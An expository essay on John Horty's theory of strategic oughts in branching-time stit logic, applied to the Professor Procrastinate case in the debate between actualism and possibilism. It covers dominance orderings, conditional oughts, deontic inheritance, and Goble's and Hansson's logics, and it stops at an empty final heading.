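# John Horty on actualism, possibilism and strategic oughts

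## Professor Procrastinate and choice in branching time

Actualism and possibilism are rival views in ethics about how what a person would do later affects what they ought to do now. Actualists hold that whether someone ought to do an act depends on what they would in fact do afterwards. Possibilists hold that someone ought to do an act if it belongs to the best course of action they could follow, whatever they would do later. Philosophers have argued over the two views since the 1970s, often using deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. In *Strategic Oughts*, the last chapter of his book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), the American philosopher and logician John Horty developed a theory of what an agent ought to do over a series of choices and used it to analyse the dispute.

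Most of the literature centres on one example. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he can do is accept and then write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, though nothing would prevent him from writing it, and the book will get no review, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, somebody less suited will review it. Jackson and Pargetter (1986) told the story in this form in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the original comes from a 1978 paper by Holly Smith, who then published as Holly Goldman.

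Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting and not writing 0. These numbers are illustrative, and for most purposes only their order matters.

Actualists and possibilists agree that Procrastinate can write the review, since procrastination is a vice and not a compulsion, and that he would not write it. Both also assume, largely for convenience, that there is a definite fact about what he would freely do. They disagree about whether his obligation on the day the invitation arrives depends on what he can do or on what he would do.

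An actualist compares what would follow each answer. Accepting would lead to neglect and is worth 0, while declining is worth 5, so Procrastinate ought to decline. The argument gets stronger as the stakes rise. If somebody would die from his neglect, a possibilist still has to say that he ought to accept. Goldman's (1976) *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* takes its motto from a character in Iris Murdoch's novel *The Bell*, who recommends the lower act that one can sustain over the higher act that one bungles. People seem to reason this way about their own interests too. In an example of Christopher Woodard's, a nervous flyer would do best to buy a plane ticket and board, but if he bought the ticket he would not board. It is hard to believe that he ought to buy it.

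Actualists add that a friend who knew Procrastinate well would tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agreed that the friend should give this advice but denied that Procrastinate ought to decline. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, but he still ought to do so. Other possibilists say that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and a conditional obligation to decline if he is not going to write. The story stipulates that he is not going to write, so this reply gives actualists the verdict they want, but it doesn't settle which obligation he should act on when he answers the letter.

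The best argument for possibilism is that actualists let people off too easily. Procrastinate himself is the only obstacle to a good review. If his readiness to shirk cancels his duty to accept, then having a bad character can leave a person with fewer duties. High stakes strengthen this argument, just as they strengthened the actualist's. If a murderer could easily refrain from killing anyone, but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, an actualist has to say that he ought to kill one today.

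The logician Richmond Thomason (1981) made a related point about deliberation in *Deontic Logic and the Role of Freedom in Moral Deliberation*, a talk he wrote in 1976. He described a referee who has promised to read papers for a journal. The referee remembers the times he agreed to read a paper and then got stuck, with terrible results for the author, and concludes that he ought to send the new one back unread. It would be negligent to ignore such doubts about someone else, such as an unreliable babysitter. But the referee is deliberating about his own conduct, and the purpose of deliberating is to settle what he will do. Thomason thought the referee's mistake was to treat himself as another person. He admitted that this sets a heroic standard, and that a world in which everyone lived by it might go no better, since many referees would behave abominably.

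Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, was only partly persuaded. Years of experience can show a person that his future self is unreliable, and someone who overeats should not keep junk food in the house, however firm today's resolution feels. Baker concluded that each side reduces the other to absurdity because ordinary moral thinking is inconsistent. But the two sides may be applying "ought" to different things. The actualist is judging an answer that Procrastinate gives today, and the possibilist is judging a course of action that takes him weeks.

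### Jackson and Pargetter's two claims

As actualists, Jackson and Pargetter held that Procrastinate ought not to accept, but they also held that he ought to accept and write. Both claims follow from the same test, on which an agent ought to do an act if and only if what he would do if he did it is better than what he would do if he did not.

The test implies that Procrastinate ought not to accept, because if he accepted he would neglect the review, for a value of 0, and if he did not accept the value would be 5. The same test implies that he ought to accept and write the review, because the value would then be 10, and otherwise he would either decline, for 5, or accept and neglect the review, for 0.

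The obvious objection is that he cannot do both. Jackson and Pargetter took it seriously, since they insisted that a person must always be able to meet all of his or her obligations, whatever the correct ethical theory is. They answered that Procrastinate ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he does accept and write, that conditional is false, so he has no obligation to decline and has done all that he ought.

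This works as long as there is a definite fact about what he would do. Chappell (2009), in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, pointed out that it fails when there is only a probability that he would write. Suppose Procrastinate would have a one-in-ten chance of writing if he accepted. With the values above, accepting is then worth 1 on average and declining is worth 5, so even if he accepts and writes, he has done something he ought not to have done.

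Jackson and Pargetter's second defence was to tie each ought to a set of options. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are just "accept" and "decline", but he ought to accept and write if the options also include what he does after accepting. They object to incompatible oughts only when they come from the same set. They therefore agree with the possibilists about the longer act of accepting and writing.

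A test that compares an act with whatever the agent would otherwise do can make almost any act obligatory, if the alternative is bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and who would kill someone if he did not gamble. By this test, he ought to gamble. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that he also ought to go to work, given a wider set of options. Chappell (2009), in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, suspected that the only question left after this answer is how to read the English phrase "ought I to?". That may be right about the gambler, but the two claims about Procrastinate also raise a logical problem, which remains on any reading of "ought" for someone who uses the word in the same sense in both claims.

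The cost is deontic inheritance. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, states the principle in this way, with O for "it ought to be that":

If p entails q, then Op entails Oq.

Let A stand for "Procrastinate accepts" and W for "Procrastinate writes". A-and-W entails A, so inheritance yields O(A) from O(A and W). Jackson and Pargetter assert O(A and W) but deny O(A). They also assert O(not-A), so if they kept inheritance they would have to say both that he ought to accept and that he ought not to.

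Standard deontic logic, the simplest system in the field, includes the inheritance principle. Op is true when p holds in every ideal world, so if p entails q, Oq is true as well. This hardly refutes actualism. Nair thinks the standard system has too little structure to settle the question, and he describes a consistent alternative that Lou Goble published in 1990. In Goble's logic, roughly, Op is true when the nearest worlds where p holds are better than the nearest worlds where it fails. This makes both of Jackson and Pargetter's claims true. Goble's logic still rules out Op together with O(not-p), but it lacks both inheritance and the rule that two separate oughts add up to one ought to do both things. It has to lack that rule, because otherwise it would imply that Procrastinate ought to accept, write and not accept.

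Not every actualist has to accept this consequence. Goldman settled on a principle that first selects, from the acts open to the agent now, the one with the best sequel, and only then determines what the agent ought to do next. On this principle, Procrastinate ought to decline. He has no obligation to accept and write, so inheritance cannot yield a duty to accept. But Goldman has to give up the claim that he ought to do the best he can, which possibilists insist on.

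### Where the dispute came from

Inheritance has been part of the debate from the beginning. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman trace the debate to a 1968 article in which Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism is formally incoherent. Castañeda assumed that someone who ought to do A and B ought to do A and ought to do B. This follows from inheritance, because a conjunction entails each of its parts. He also took utilitarians to hold that a person ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about more good than any alternative. If doing A and B together is best, then the person ought to do each of them, so A must produce more good than B, and B more good than A.

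Lars Bergström replied that A and B are not alternatives if a person can do both. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal attached times to the acts, so that A only has to be the best act at the first time and B the best at the second. Harold Zellner then found a case in which attaching times does not help. Tom would do best to drive to campus and teach his class, and second best to lend his car to two people for a date. But if he drove to campus he would skip the class, which is worst of all. As in Procrastinate's case, the first step of the best plan, here driving to campus, is not the best thing to do at the time.

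Prawitz and Westphal had in effect defended possibilism before it had that name. Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel, working independently, published the first actualist theories in 1976. Among the deontic logicians who joined the debate, Thomason and, in a 1983 paper, Lloyd Humberstone took the possibilist side.

### Moments, histories and choices

Goldman had drawn a tree for her main example, in which a lecturer named Jones can go to the office or stay at home and faces further choices either way. Horty's formal setting gives such trees an exact meaning. Horty (1996) explains in *Agency and obligation* that the setting combines Arthur Prior's tense logic for an undetermined future with a logic of action by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff.

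Branching time consists of a set of moments ordered by earlier and later. A moment is roughly a state of the whole world at an instant. The ordering can branch toward the future but never toward the past, so if two different moments both come before a third, one of them comes before the other. A history is a complete path through this tree of moments, extending as far back and as far forward as the tree goes. Many histories can pass through the same moment, and each is a way things might still turn out.

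It follows that a statement about the future often has no truth value at a moment alone. Whether it is true that Procrastinate will write depends on which history we consider. Horty therefore evaluates every statement at a moment on a history, written m/h. "It will be that p" is true at m/h when p is true at some later moment on h. If a statement is true at m on every history through m, it is settled at m, and nothing anyone does from then on can make it false.

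At each moment, an agent's choice partitions the histories through that moment into groups, so that every history belongs to exactly one group. Each group is an action open to the agent. By acting, the agent confines the future to one of these groups, and can do no more than that at a single moment. Which history in the group comes about may depend on chance, on other people, or on what the same agent chooses later. If two histories still run together for a while after a moment, they must fall in the same group at that moment, because nobody can choose now between futures that have not yet divided. This restriction matters a good deal for Procrastinate.

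"Stit" is short for "sees to it that", and it names a family of logics in which an agent sees to something when the agent's choice guarantees it. Horty works mainly with the simplest operator, cstit:

"α cstit p" is true at m/h if and only if p is true at m on every history in the action that α performs at m on h.

McNamara, in his review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, raised some doubts about this as an account of doing things. By this definition, a gunman who shoots his victim did not see to it that the victim was hit if a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course. The definition also implies that every agent sees to every necessary truth. Neither problem matters much in the present case, because only Procrastinate's own choices affect the outcome. Finally, each history has a numerical value, which is the same at every moment on it.

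Procrastinate's tree has two choice moments and three histories. At the first moment, m₁, he either accepts or declines the invitation to review. If he declines, the history is h₃, which has a value of 5. If he accepts, he reaches the second moment, m₂, where he either writes the review (h₁, with a value of 10) or does not (h₂, with a value of 0). His two actions at m₁ are therefore {h₁, h₂}, which is accepting, and {h₃}, which is declining. At m₂ they are {h₁} and {h₂}.

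Under the definition of cstit, Procrastinate sees to it that he accepts by accepting at m₁. He does not see to it that he will write, even on h₁, where he will, because accepting leaves h₂ open. He can see to it immediately that he will never write the review by declining, but he has no action that guarantees the review until m₂. So he can accept and write in one sense, but in another sense he cannot do so at m₁. The story as philosophers usually tell it conflates the two senses.

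At m₁ both h₁ and h₂ are open, and nothing in the tree marks h₂ as what would happen if Procrastinate accepted, although the actualist's whole argument rests on that fact. *Probabilism* (2023) argues that the debate in general faces the same difficulty, because true statements about what a person would freely do conflict with the idea that freedom needs an open future. The possibilist has a different problem. The best course of action is to accept at m₁ and write at m₂, which is not one of the two actions at m₁. To say that Procrastinate ought to follow it, Horty needed strategies, which pick an action at each of several moments, and a dominance ordering to compare them.

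## From one choice to a series of choices

Horty built his theory of strategies on an account of single choices that he had published five years before the book. There he borrowed the idea of dominance from decision theory, which uses it when the outcomes of a choice can't be assigned probabilities. One option dominates another when it does at least as well in every circumstance the agent does not control, and better in at least one. The result is the momentary ought, which covers only what an agent can guarantee by acting now.

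### The momentary ought

An action is a set of histories and every history has a value, so Horty starts by comparing sets of histories. If K and K′ are sets of histories through the same moment, then

K ≤ K′ if and only if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in K and every h′ in K′.

K′ is better than K when K ≤ K′ holds and K′ ≤ K does not. This is a demanding test, because the worst history in K′ has to be at least as good as the best one in K. A set with the values 7 and 6 is better than a set with the values 5 and 2, but if one set has the values 10 and 0 and the other has only the value 5, neither is better. McNamara noticed that a set is at least as good as itself only if all its histories have the same value. This is odd for such a relation, but it does no harm here, since no set can be better than itself.

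If Horty compared actions only as sets, he would miss some obvious verdicts. Suppose Ann can plant wheat or barley, while her neighbour Bob decides at the same moment whether to drain his land. Wheat is worth 10 if he drains it and 3 if he doesn't, while barley is worth 8 if he drains it and 1 if he doesn't. Ann does better with wheat whatever Bob does, but the sets {10, 3} and {8, 1} are incomparable because wheat's worst outcome, 3, is less than barley's best, 8.

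Horty therefore compares actions state by state. A state is one combination of choices by all the other agents at that moment, possibly including nature. K′ weakly dominates K when K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S, where K ∩ S is the set of histories in both K and S. K′ dominates K when K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′. The comparison makes sense only if Ann's choice does not affect which states are possible. Stit theory ensures this by requiring that every combination of simultaneous choices leaves at least one history open.

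An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it. The momentary ought then has this truth condition:

"α ought to see to it that p" is true at m/h if and only if p is true at m on every history in every optimal action open to α at m.

Nair points out that this condition is a theorem of Horty's system for finite cases, not his official definition. If an agent had infinitely many actions, each worse than the next, none would be optimal, and the condition would make everything obligatory. Bartha (2002), in a review also titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, roughly states the general definition: for every available action that fails to guarantee p, some action that guarantees p dominates it. Procrastinate has two actions at each moment, so the simpler condition is enough for his case.

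The right-hand side of the condition does not depend on the history h, so what an agent ought to do at a moment is the same on every history through that moment, whatever the agent goes on to do. The condition also implies that an agent ought to see to something only if some available action guarantees it. It preserves deontic inheritance for the same reason that standard deontic logic does.

On a simpler theory, an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be the case that the agent does it, and something ought to be the case if it holds in all the best histories. Horty rejected this theory because of an example in which an agent can keep $5 or stake it on a bet that pays $10 or nothing. In the best history, the agent gambles and wins, so it ought to be the case that the agent gambles, but it hardly follows that the agent ought to gamble. The momentary ought does not require gambling,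 because gambling does not dominate keeping the money. Bartha objected that the outcomes are all equally good if the bookmaker's money counts too, but he thought a different example would avoid the problem, such as one about research that might bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

The example includes no probabilities. Horty avoided expected values because he thought probabilities, especially of what people will choose, are often unavailable or meaningless. McNamara argued that this leaves agents with far too few obligations. Suppose someone has a duty to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. At any junction, another driver could run a red light and kill her. Driving therefore does not dominate staying at home, so under Horty's theory she has no obligation to keep the appointment. McNamara allowed that Horty may be right about what is reasonable for someone who knows nothing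 beyond what the model contains. But people usually know more than that about other drivers, and most people also know a good deal about themselves.

### Procrastinate's answer as a single choice

Nobody else's choices matter when Procrastinate answers the invitation, so there is only one state, which contains all three histories. We can therefore test for dominance by comparing the two actions directly as sets of histories. Accepting has the values 10 and 0, and declining has the value 5. Neither action dominates the other, because accepting can turn out better or worse than declining. Both actions are therefore optimal.

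It follows that Procrastinate ought to see to something at m₁ only if accepting and declining each guarantee it. Neither choice guarantees the other, so he is obligated neither to accept nor to decline, contrary to both actualism and possibilism.

Procrastinate's values are the same as the gambler's, and so is the verdict. The calculation leaves out the fact that Procrastinate himself, not a coin, determines whether accepting turns out well. Nair observes that the verdict would be the same if the agent had no later choices and the histories simply divided. The momentary ought resembles actualism in giving an agent's own future choices no special treatment, but unlike actualism, it does not pick out one history as the one that would follow.

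Nair also has a more serious objection, based on an example from Michael Zimmerman. A man is invited to a former girlfriend's wedding, and he would behave badly if he went. Nair assigns a value of 10 to going and behaving well, 2 to declining, and −5 to going and behaving badly, so the case has the same structure as Procrastinate's. The man has no momentary obligation to accept or to decline. He also has no obligation to avoid both accepting and misbehaving, because only declining guarantees that he avoids this, and he is not obliged to decline. Likewise, the theory does not require Procrastinate to avoid accepting the review and then neglecting it. Nair finds it hard to deny that an agent in such a case ought to avoid the worst outcome, and concludes that the theory does not treat the case sensibly.

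The theory could not add an obligation at m₁ not to accept and then neglect the review without implying, as the actualist holds, that Procrastinate ought to decline. Declining is the only action at m₁ that guarantees he will not accept and then neglect it. Under the momentary ought, he ought to write the review at m₂, because writing has the value 10 and not writing has the value 0, so writing dominates. But he cannot be obligated at m₁ to accept and write, whatever the values are, because no action open to him at m₁ guarantees the review. If declining were worth −100, he would be obligated to accept, but still not to accept and write.

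### Strategies and fields

A strategy for an agent is a function that assigns to each moment in some set one of the actions open to the agent there. The set of moments is the strategy's domain. Procrastinate's best strategy assigns accepting to m₁ and writing to m₂.

The definitions that follow are from chapter 7 of Horty's book. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006) restate them in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, to connect Horty's theory with a logic that computer scientists use to reason about what groups of agents can bring about. In their slightly adapted version, time goes in discrete steps, the choices of all the agents together determine the next moment, and groups as well as individuals can have strategies. None of these changes affects Procrastinate's case.

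An action directly selects a set of histories, but a strategy does so through several choices. A strategy σ admits a history h if and only if

(i) h passes through at least one moment in the domain of σ, and

(ii) at every such moment, h belongs to the action that σ assigns there.

The strategy of accepting and writing admits h₁, which belongs to accepting at m₁ and to writing at m₂. It does not admit h₂, which belongs to accepting but not to writing, or h₃, which does not belong to accepting. Clause (i) excludes histories that pass through none of the moments the strategy covers. Without it, a strategy that covered only m₂ would admit h₃, on which Procrastinate declines, because h₃ never reaches m₂.

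To compare strategies fairly, Horty needs them to cover the same stretch of the future, which he calls a field. A field at a moment m is a set of moments that contains m and possibly some later moments. If it includes a later moment, it also includes every moment between m and that one. Broersen and colleagues always take the field to be the whole future from m, but Horty allows smaller ones. If we leave out moments at which Procrastinate has nothing to choose, the two fields of interest at m₁ are {m₁} and {m₁, m₂}.

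Horty puts two conditions on the strategies in a field. A strategy must be complete, meaning it assigns an action to every moment in the field that lies on a history it admits. In the field {m₁, m₂}, a strategy that specifies only accepting at m₁ is incomplete, because it leads to m₂ and assigns no action there. A strategy must also be irredundant, meaning every moment in its domain lies on some history it admits. The strategy of declining at m₁ and writing at m₂ is redundant, because someone who declines never reaches m₂.

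Game theorists usually count "decline, but write if you had accepted" and "decline, but neglect the review if you had accepted" as two different strategies. Horty recognizes only one strategy of declining. It doesn't specify what Procrastinate would have done at m₂, which is the fact actualists care about.

### Strategic ability

Horty then defines a second kind of ability. An agent has the strategic ability to see to it that p, relative to a field, if and only if some strategy in that field guarantees p. A strategy guarantees p when p is true at the present moment on every history the strategy admits. At m₁, Procrastinate has no single action that guarantees the review, but he has a strategy that does. In this sense, even before he answers the letter, he can accept and write the review.

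Horty defines the ability to see to something through a single action in two stages. He first says what it is for an agent to see to something, and then adds that this is possible. This method breaks down for strategies. At any moment, each history belongs to exactly one of the agent's actions, so it determines which action the agent is performing. But it may not determine which strategy the agent is following, because the same history can be admissible under two different strategies.

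Suppose that after Procrastinate accepts, the editor may send him either a short book or a long one. One strategy is to accept and write the review in either case. Another is to accept and write the review only if the book is short. Both strategies admit the history on which he accepts, gets the short book and reviews it, but only the first guarantees a review. So we cannot tell from this history alone whether Procrastinate is strategically seeing to it that there will be a review.

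Horty therefore uses a single operator for "has the strategic ability to see to it that", which Broersen and colleagues call "fused". It means only that some strategy has the required effect, so nobody has to say which strategy the agent is following. *A STIT-extension of ATL*, a companion paper by Broersen, Herzig and Troquard from the same year, reports that Horty suggested two ways of defining the separate operator but avoided choosing between them by never using it on its own.

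The companion paper also discusses whether it can be true at a moment that an agent is following a strategy. A man who sets off for the railway station may change his mind halfway and go for a beer. When he leaves home, perhaps we can say only that he is committed to going to the station. Broersen and colleagues reply that we cannot understand this commitment unless we already understand what it would be to carry out the strategy. Their solution is to evaluate statements at a pair consisting of a strategy and a state of the world, so they do not have to infer the strategy from the history.

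If Procrastinate accepts fully intending to write, it is unclear whether he is already carrying out the better strategy or has only done something compatible with it. Horty's theory of obligation does not depend on the answer, because it ranks the available strategies regardless of which one he is carrying out.

### The strategic ought

Horty compares strategies by the sets of histories they admit. If Adh(σ) is the set of histories that σ admits, then for an agent acting alone,

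σ ≤ σ′ if and only if Adh(σ) ≤ Adh(σ′),

where the ordering of sets is the same as before. One strategy dominates another when it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold, and a strategy is optimal in a field if no other strategy in the field dominates it. Where other agents are acting too, it is harder to say which circumstances a strategy leaves untouched, and Horty did not extend the definition to them.

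The strategic ought has the same form as the momentary one. In finite cases, and relative to a field at m:

α strategically ought to see to it that p at m/h if and only if p is true at m on every history admitted by every optimal strategy in the field.

In the field {m₁, m₂}, Procrastinate has three strategies that are complete and irredundant:

| Strategy | At m₁ | At m₂ | Admits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
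| σ₁ | accept | write | h₁ | 10 |
| σ₂ | accept | do not write | h₂ | 0 |
| σ₃ | decline | (never reached) | h₃ | 5 |

Each strategy admits a single history, so strategies can be compared by the values of those histories. σ₁ has value 10, so it dominates both σ₃, with value 5, and σ₂, with value 0. σ₁ is therefore the only optimal strategy, and Procrastinate ought to see to whatever it guarantees. It guarantees that he accepts and writes, so he ought to accept and write. Inheritance also holds for the strategic ought, so he ought to accept.

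This is the possibilist's verdict, and Nair reaches the corresponding result for the wedding. In his version, the man also chooses how to spend the day if he stays at home, which adds a fourth strategy. Both ways of staying at home are worth only 2, so accepting and behaving well is still best. The strategic ought also supplies the obligation that Nair found missing. Because σ₁ guarantees that Procrastinate will not accept and then neglect the review, he ought to see to it that he does not do so, and he can meet this obligation without declining.

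The verdict does not depend on how bad the neglect would be or how likely Procrastinate is to follow σ₂. If h₂ were worth −1,000 because somebody would die, σ₁ would still be worth 10 and σ₃ 5. The theory excludes bad strategies from the comparison once a better one is available, however strongly the agent is inclined to follow them. An actualist will find this the theory's least attractive feature.

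The theory now distinguishes Procrastinate from the gambler, although their outcomes have the same values, because only Procrastinate can guarantee his best outcome by choosing well twice. If the coin lands after the gambler has placed the bet, extending the field to include the toss makes no difference, because the gambler has nothing to choose there. The strategy of gambling still admits one history worth 10 and another worth 0, so it does not dominate keeping the $5.

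For the same reason, a strategic ought always implies the corresponding strategic ability. If the field contains finitely many strategies, at least one is optimal. That strategy guarantees whatever the agent ought to see to, so the agent has a strategy for bringing it about. Procrastinate can therefore do what he ought to do, provided that "can" covers both of his choices.

If the field contains only m₁, the two oughts coincide. A strategy is then a single action at m₁, since m₂ lies outside the field, and the histories it admits are the histories in that action. Procrastinate has two strategies: accepting, with the values 10 and 0, and declining, with the value 5. Neither dominates the other, so he may do either. Adding m₂ to the field splits accepting into a strategy worth 10 and a strategy worth 0, and with this change alone, he ought to accept.

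## What Horty concluded about actualism and possibilism

Horty turned to the dispute in the final section of his chapter, after defining the strategic ought. McNamara calls the chapter a "thumbnail sketch" and this discussion brief. The strategic ought gives possibilists the verdict they want, since it requires Procrastinate to accept and write when the field includes both of his choices. But according to Nair, Horty himself noted that his theory has no obvious way of accommodating actualists' reasoning. The closest he came was a conditional ought, which says that Procrastinate ought to decline given that he will not write.

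Horty's conclusion is weaker than an argument for possibilism. The abstract of *Strategic Oughts* describes the new operator as a way to analyse the debate, and Bartha praised the book for modelling rival positions within utilitarianism even-handedly. The possibilist verdict also depends on the field, and Horty gave no rule for choosing one, whereas a possibilist thinks that Procrastinate ought, without qualification, to accept.

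Still, Horty was not entirely neutral. Nair points out that Horty did not endorse the momentary ought as an analysis of such cases, and the strategic ought he used in its place agrees with the possibilists. He also meant his theory as an account of what agents ought to do, not just as a notation for expressing any moral view. If the account is right, and the longer field is the right one for Procrastinate, then actualists are wrong about what Procrastinate ought to do.

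### The conditional ought

Horty had already extended the momentary ought to conditional obligations in chapter 5. The general idea is an old one in deontic logic. In the standard version, which Pigozzi and van der Torre explain in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (2017), it ought to be that q, given p, when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Worlds where p fails are ignored, however good they are.

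Logicians developed this device for cases where someone fails in a duty. In Roderick Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. But if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. This last obligation concerns the best he can do given that he will not go.

Procrastinate's conditional obligation works in the same way. He writes on h₁, so the condition that he does not write leaves only h₂ and h₃. Accepting then contains only h₂, with a value of 0, and declining still contains h₃, with a value of 5. Declining therefore dominates accepting, and given that he does not write, he ought to decline. Comparing strategies gives the same answer, because the condition excludes σ₁ and σ₃ is better than σ₂.

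In Nair's tree for the wedding, the condition that gives the intended result is "if he accepts, he misbehaves", which also holds on the histories where the man declines. The condition "he misbehaves" holds on only one history, where he accepts, because he behaves well on both histories where he stays at home. If we keep only that history, we can't compare accepting with declining. In Procrastinate's tree, the corresponding conditions hold on the same histories, because he doesn't write the review if he declines it.

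Nair objects that this conditional ought is uncontroversial, even for a possibilist. The formal theory supports his objection. Procrastinate can have a strategic obligation to accept and also an obligation to decline given that he does not write, because the unconditional comparison includes h₁ and the conditional one leaves it out. Actualists make the stronger claim that he ought to decline because of his future neglect.

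An actualist might try to reach the stronger claim by adding the premise that Procrastinate will not write. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this step factual detachment, which infers "it ought to be that q" from "it ought to be that q, given p" and "p". Deontic detachment replaces the second premise with "it ought to be that p". Together the two rules produce a conflict in Chisholm's example, and they would here too. Procrastinate ought to decline given that he does not write, and he will not write, so by factual detachment he ought to decline. He also ought to accept given that he writes, and he ought to write, so by deontic detachment he ought to accept. On this way of putting the dispute, actualists use factual detachment and possibilists use deontic detachment.

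The standard logic of conditional obligation does not include factual detachment, and adding the rule to Horty's theory would be awkward. At m₁, "he will not write" is true on h₂ and h₃ but false on h₁. The detached obligation would therefore hold on some histories through m₁ and not on others, whereas Horty's oughts hold on all of them or none. Detachment would be harmless if it were settled at m₁ that Procrastinate will not write. But then he would be unable to write, and possibilists would agree that he ought to decline.

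### Inheritance and the open future

Actualism fails to fit Horty's theory for two separate reasons. The simpler one is that both of Horty's oughts satisfy inheritance, so whatever values we give the outcomes, neither can make it true that Procrastinate ought to accept and write but false that he ought to accept.

An actualist can recover part of their position by using both operators. Procrastinate ought to accept and write according to the strategic ought, but he has no obligation to accept according to the momentary ought. These claims are consistent because they concern different fields, much as Jackson and Pargetter tied different oughts to different sets of options. But Jackson and Pargetter also claimed that he ought to decline, which neither of Horty's oughts implies.

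It is not obvious whether this counts against actualism or against the logic. Some philosophers think a deontic logic should be compatible with every serious ethical theory, just as ordinary logic is supposed to leave scientific questions to scientists. By that standard, inheritance cannot be a law of logic if actualism is a serious theory that violates it, even if actualism is false. Nair rejects this standard. He thinks a logic is a very abstract theory of reality, so ethical arguments can count against it, but its simplicity and explanatory power can also count against an ethical theory that conflicts with it.

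Ordinary English provides some evidence for inheritance. Blumberg and Hawthorne, in *Inheritance*, discuss an observation by the linguist Kai von Fintel. Many people think it is true that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but false that he ought to accept. Yet it sounds terrible to say that he has to accept and write but doesn't have to accept, and if inheritance fails, it is hard to see why. An actualist could answer that the sentence is false if he does accept and write. Blumberg and Hawthorne reply that it sounds just as bad when we know that he won't, which is when actualism makes it true.

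Von Fintel's explanation is close to Horty's conditional ought. He suggests that when people hear "Procrastinate ought to accept", they ignore the possibility that Procrastinate accepts and writes, and so judge the sentence false. They consider that possibility again when they hear "accept and write". Blumberg and Hawthorne object that the story explicitly leaves it possible for Procrastinate to write, so by von Fintel's standards the possibility is relevant throughout. They also argue that people can't be ignoring it because writing is too unlikely to matter. In their second version of the story, Procrastinate is generally reliable and would quite likely write the review, but if he failed, several universities would close. Blumberg and Hawthorne think that people still hesitate to say he ought to accept. Their theory keeps inheritance, but only where certain presuppositions hold.

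The other reason is that the future is open in Horty's theory. Cohen and Timmerman say the debate is about counterfactuals of freedom, statements about what a person would freely do in given circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the debate could continue without such facts, but the usual argument for declining depends on one.

Any history on which Procrastinate accepts also settles whether he writes. On h₃, however, he declines. To justify declining, an actualist has to say what would have happened if he had accepted, but h₃ does not pass through m₂ and so does not settle this. The actualist therefore lacks the fact needed to justify declining exactly when Procrastinate does what actualists think he should.

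McNamara names Thomason, who was a possibilist, as one of the champions of branching time. The framework only removes one of the actualist's premises. It does not by itself imply possibilism, since the momentary ought uses the same trees and requires neither actualism nor possibilism.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in a passage that Nair quotes, suggests a reason to leave this premise out of a theory of obligation. He considers someone deciding whether to keep some extra income or give it to charity. If the probability that she will give the money away influenced her choice, she would not be treating both options as open. This seems right for a choice that someone is making now. At m₁, however, Procrastinate is not yet choosing whether to write, and an actualist can say that he should treat his later choice as something to predict.

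### Goble's logic

Goble's logic has the structure that Horty's trees lack. Goble ranks worlds both by how good they are and by how similar they are to the actual world, and he assumes that every world is more similar to itself than any other world is. He then compares the most similar worlds where a statement holds with the most similar worlds where it fails.

We can apply this to Procrastinate by treating his three histories as worlds. In the story, if he declined, a world where he accepts and neglects the review would be closer than one where he accepts and writes it.

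| What he actually does | Closest world where he accepts | Closest world where he declines | What he ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | h₂, worth 0 | h₃, worth 5 | Decline |
| Accepts, does not write | h₂, worth 0 | h₃, worth 5 | Decline |
| Accepts and writes | h₁, worth 10 | h₃, worth 5 | Accept |

In all three cases he also ought to accept and write, since h₁ is better than either alternative. Both of Jackson and Pargetter's claims therefore hold in the first two rows, and inheritance fails.

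Without inheritance, someone can even have an obligation to do two things together and an obligation to avoid each of them. Nair describes a version of the wedding in which the man in fact stays at home and behaves. Misbehaving at home would for some reason be best, followed by going and behaving, then staying at home and behaving, and finally going and misbehaving. If he went, he would misbehave, and if he misbehaved, he would do so at home. In Goble's logic, he ought to go and behave, because that is better than what he actually does, but he also ought not to go and ought not to behave.

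Nair is more troubled that obligations in this logic depend on what the agent actually does. He changes the values in the wedding example: going and behaving is worth 4, staying at home and behaving 3, going and misbehaving 2, and staying at home and misbehaving 1. If the man went, he would misbehave. Suppose he in fact stays at home and behaves. The closest world where he stays at home is the actual one, worth 3, and the closest where he goes is worth 2, so he ought to stay at home. Now suppose he stays at home and misbehaves. Staying at home is then worth only 1, while going is still worth 2, so he ought to have gone. He acquires an obligation to go to the wedding by misbehaving at home, even though the values of the outcomes are the same in both cases.

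Nair adds that when the agent behaves at home, the world where he misbehaves at home can be just as close to the actual world as the one where he goes and misbehaves. The logic takes only the second world into account, merely because he is in fact behaving at home. Nair concludes that obligations should not depend on facts under the agent's own control, an idea that securitists have developed. Horty's oughts avoid the problem because they are the same on every history through a moment.

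A logic can also drop inheritance without using facts about what someone would do. Hansson ranks statements instead of comparing the closest worlds, and sets a threshold in the ranking. It ought to be that p when not-p falls at or below the threshold. Suppose that "he declines" ranks above the threshold, while "he does not write" and "he declines or does not write" rank below it. Then Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but it is not the case that he ought to accept. This gives an actualist a consistent way to deny inheritance, but it does not explain why declining should rank so high. The explanation would presumably have to mention what Procrastinate would do if he accepted.

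### Counterfactuals about choices

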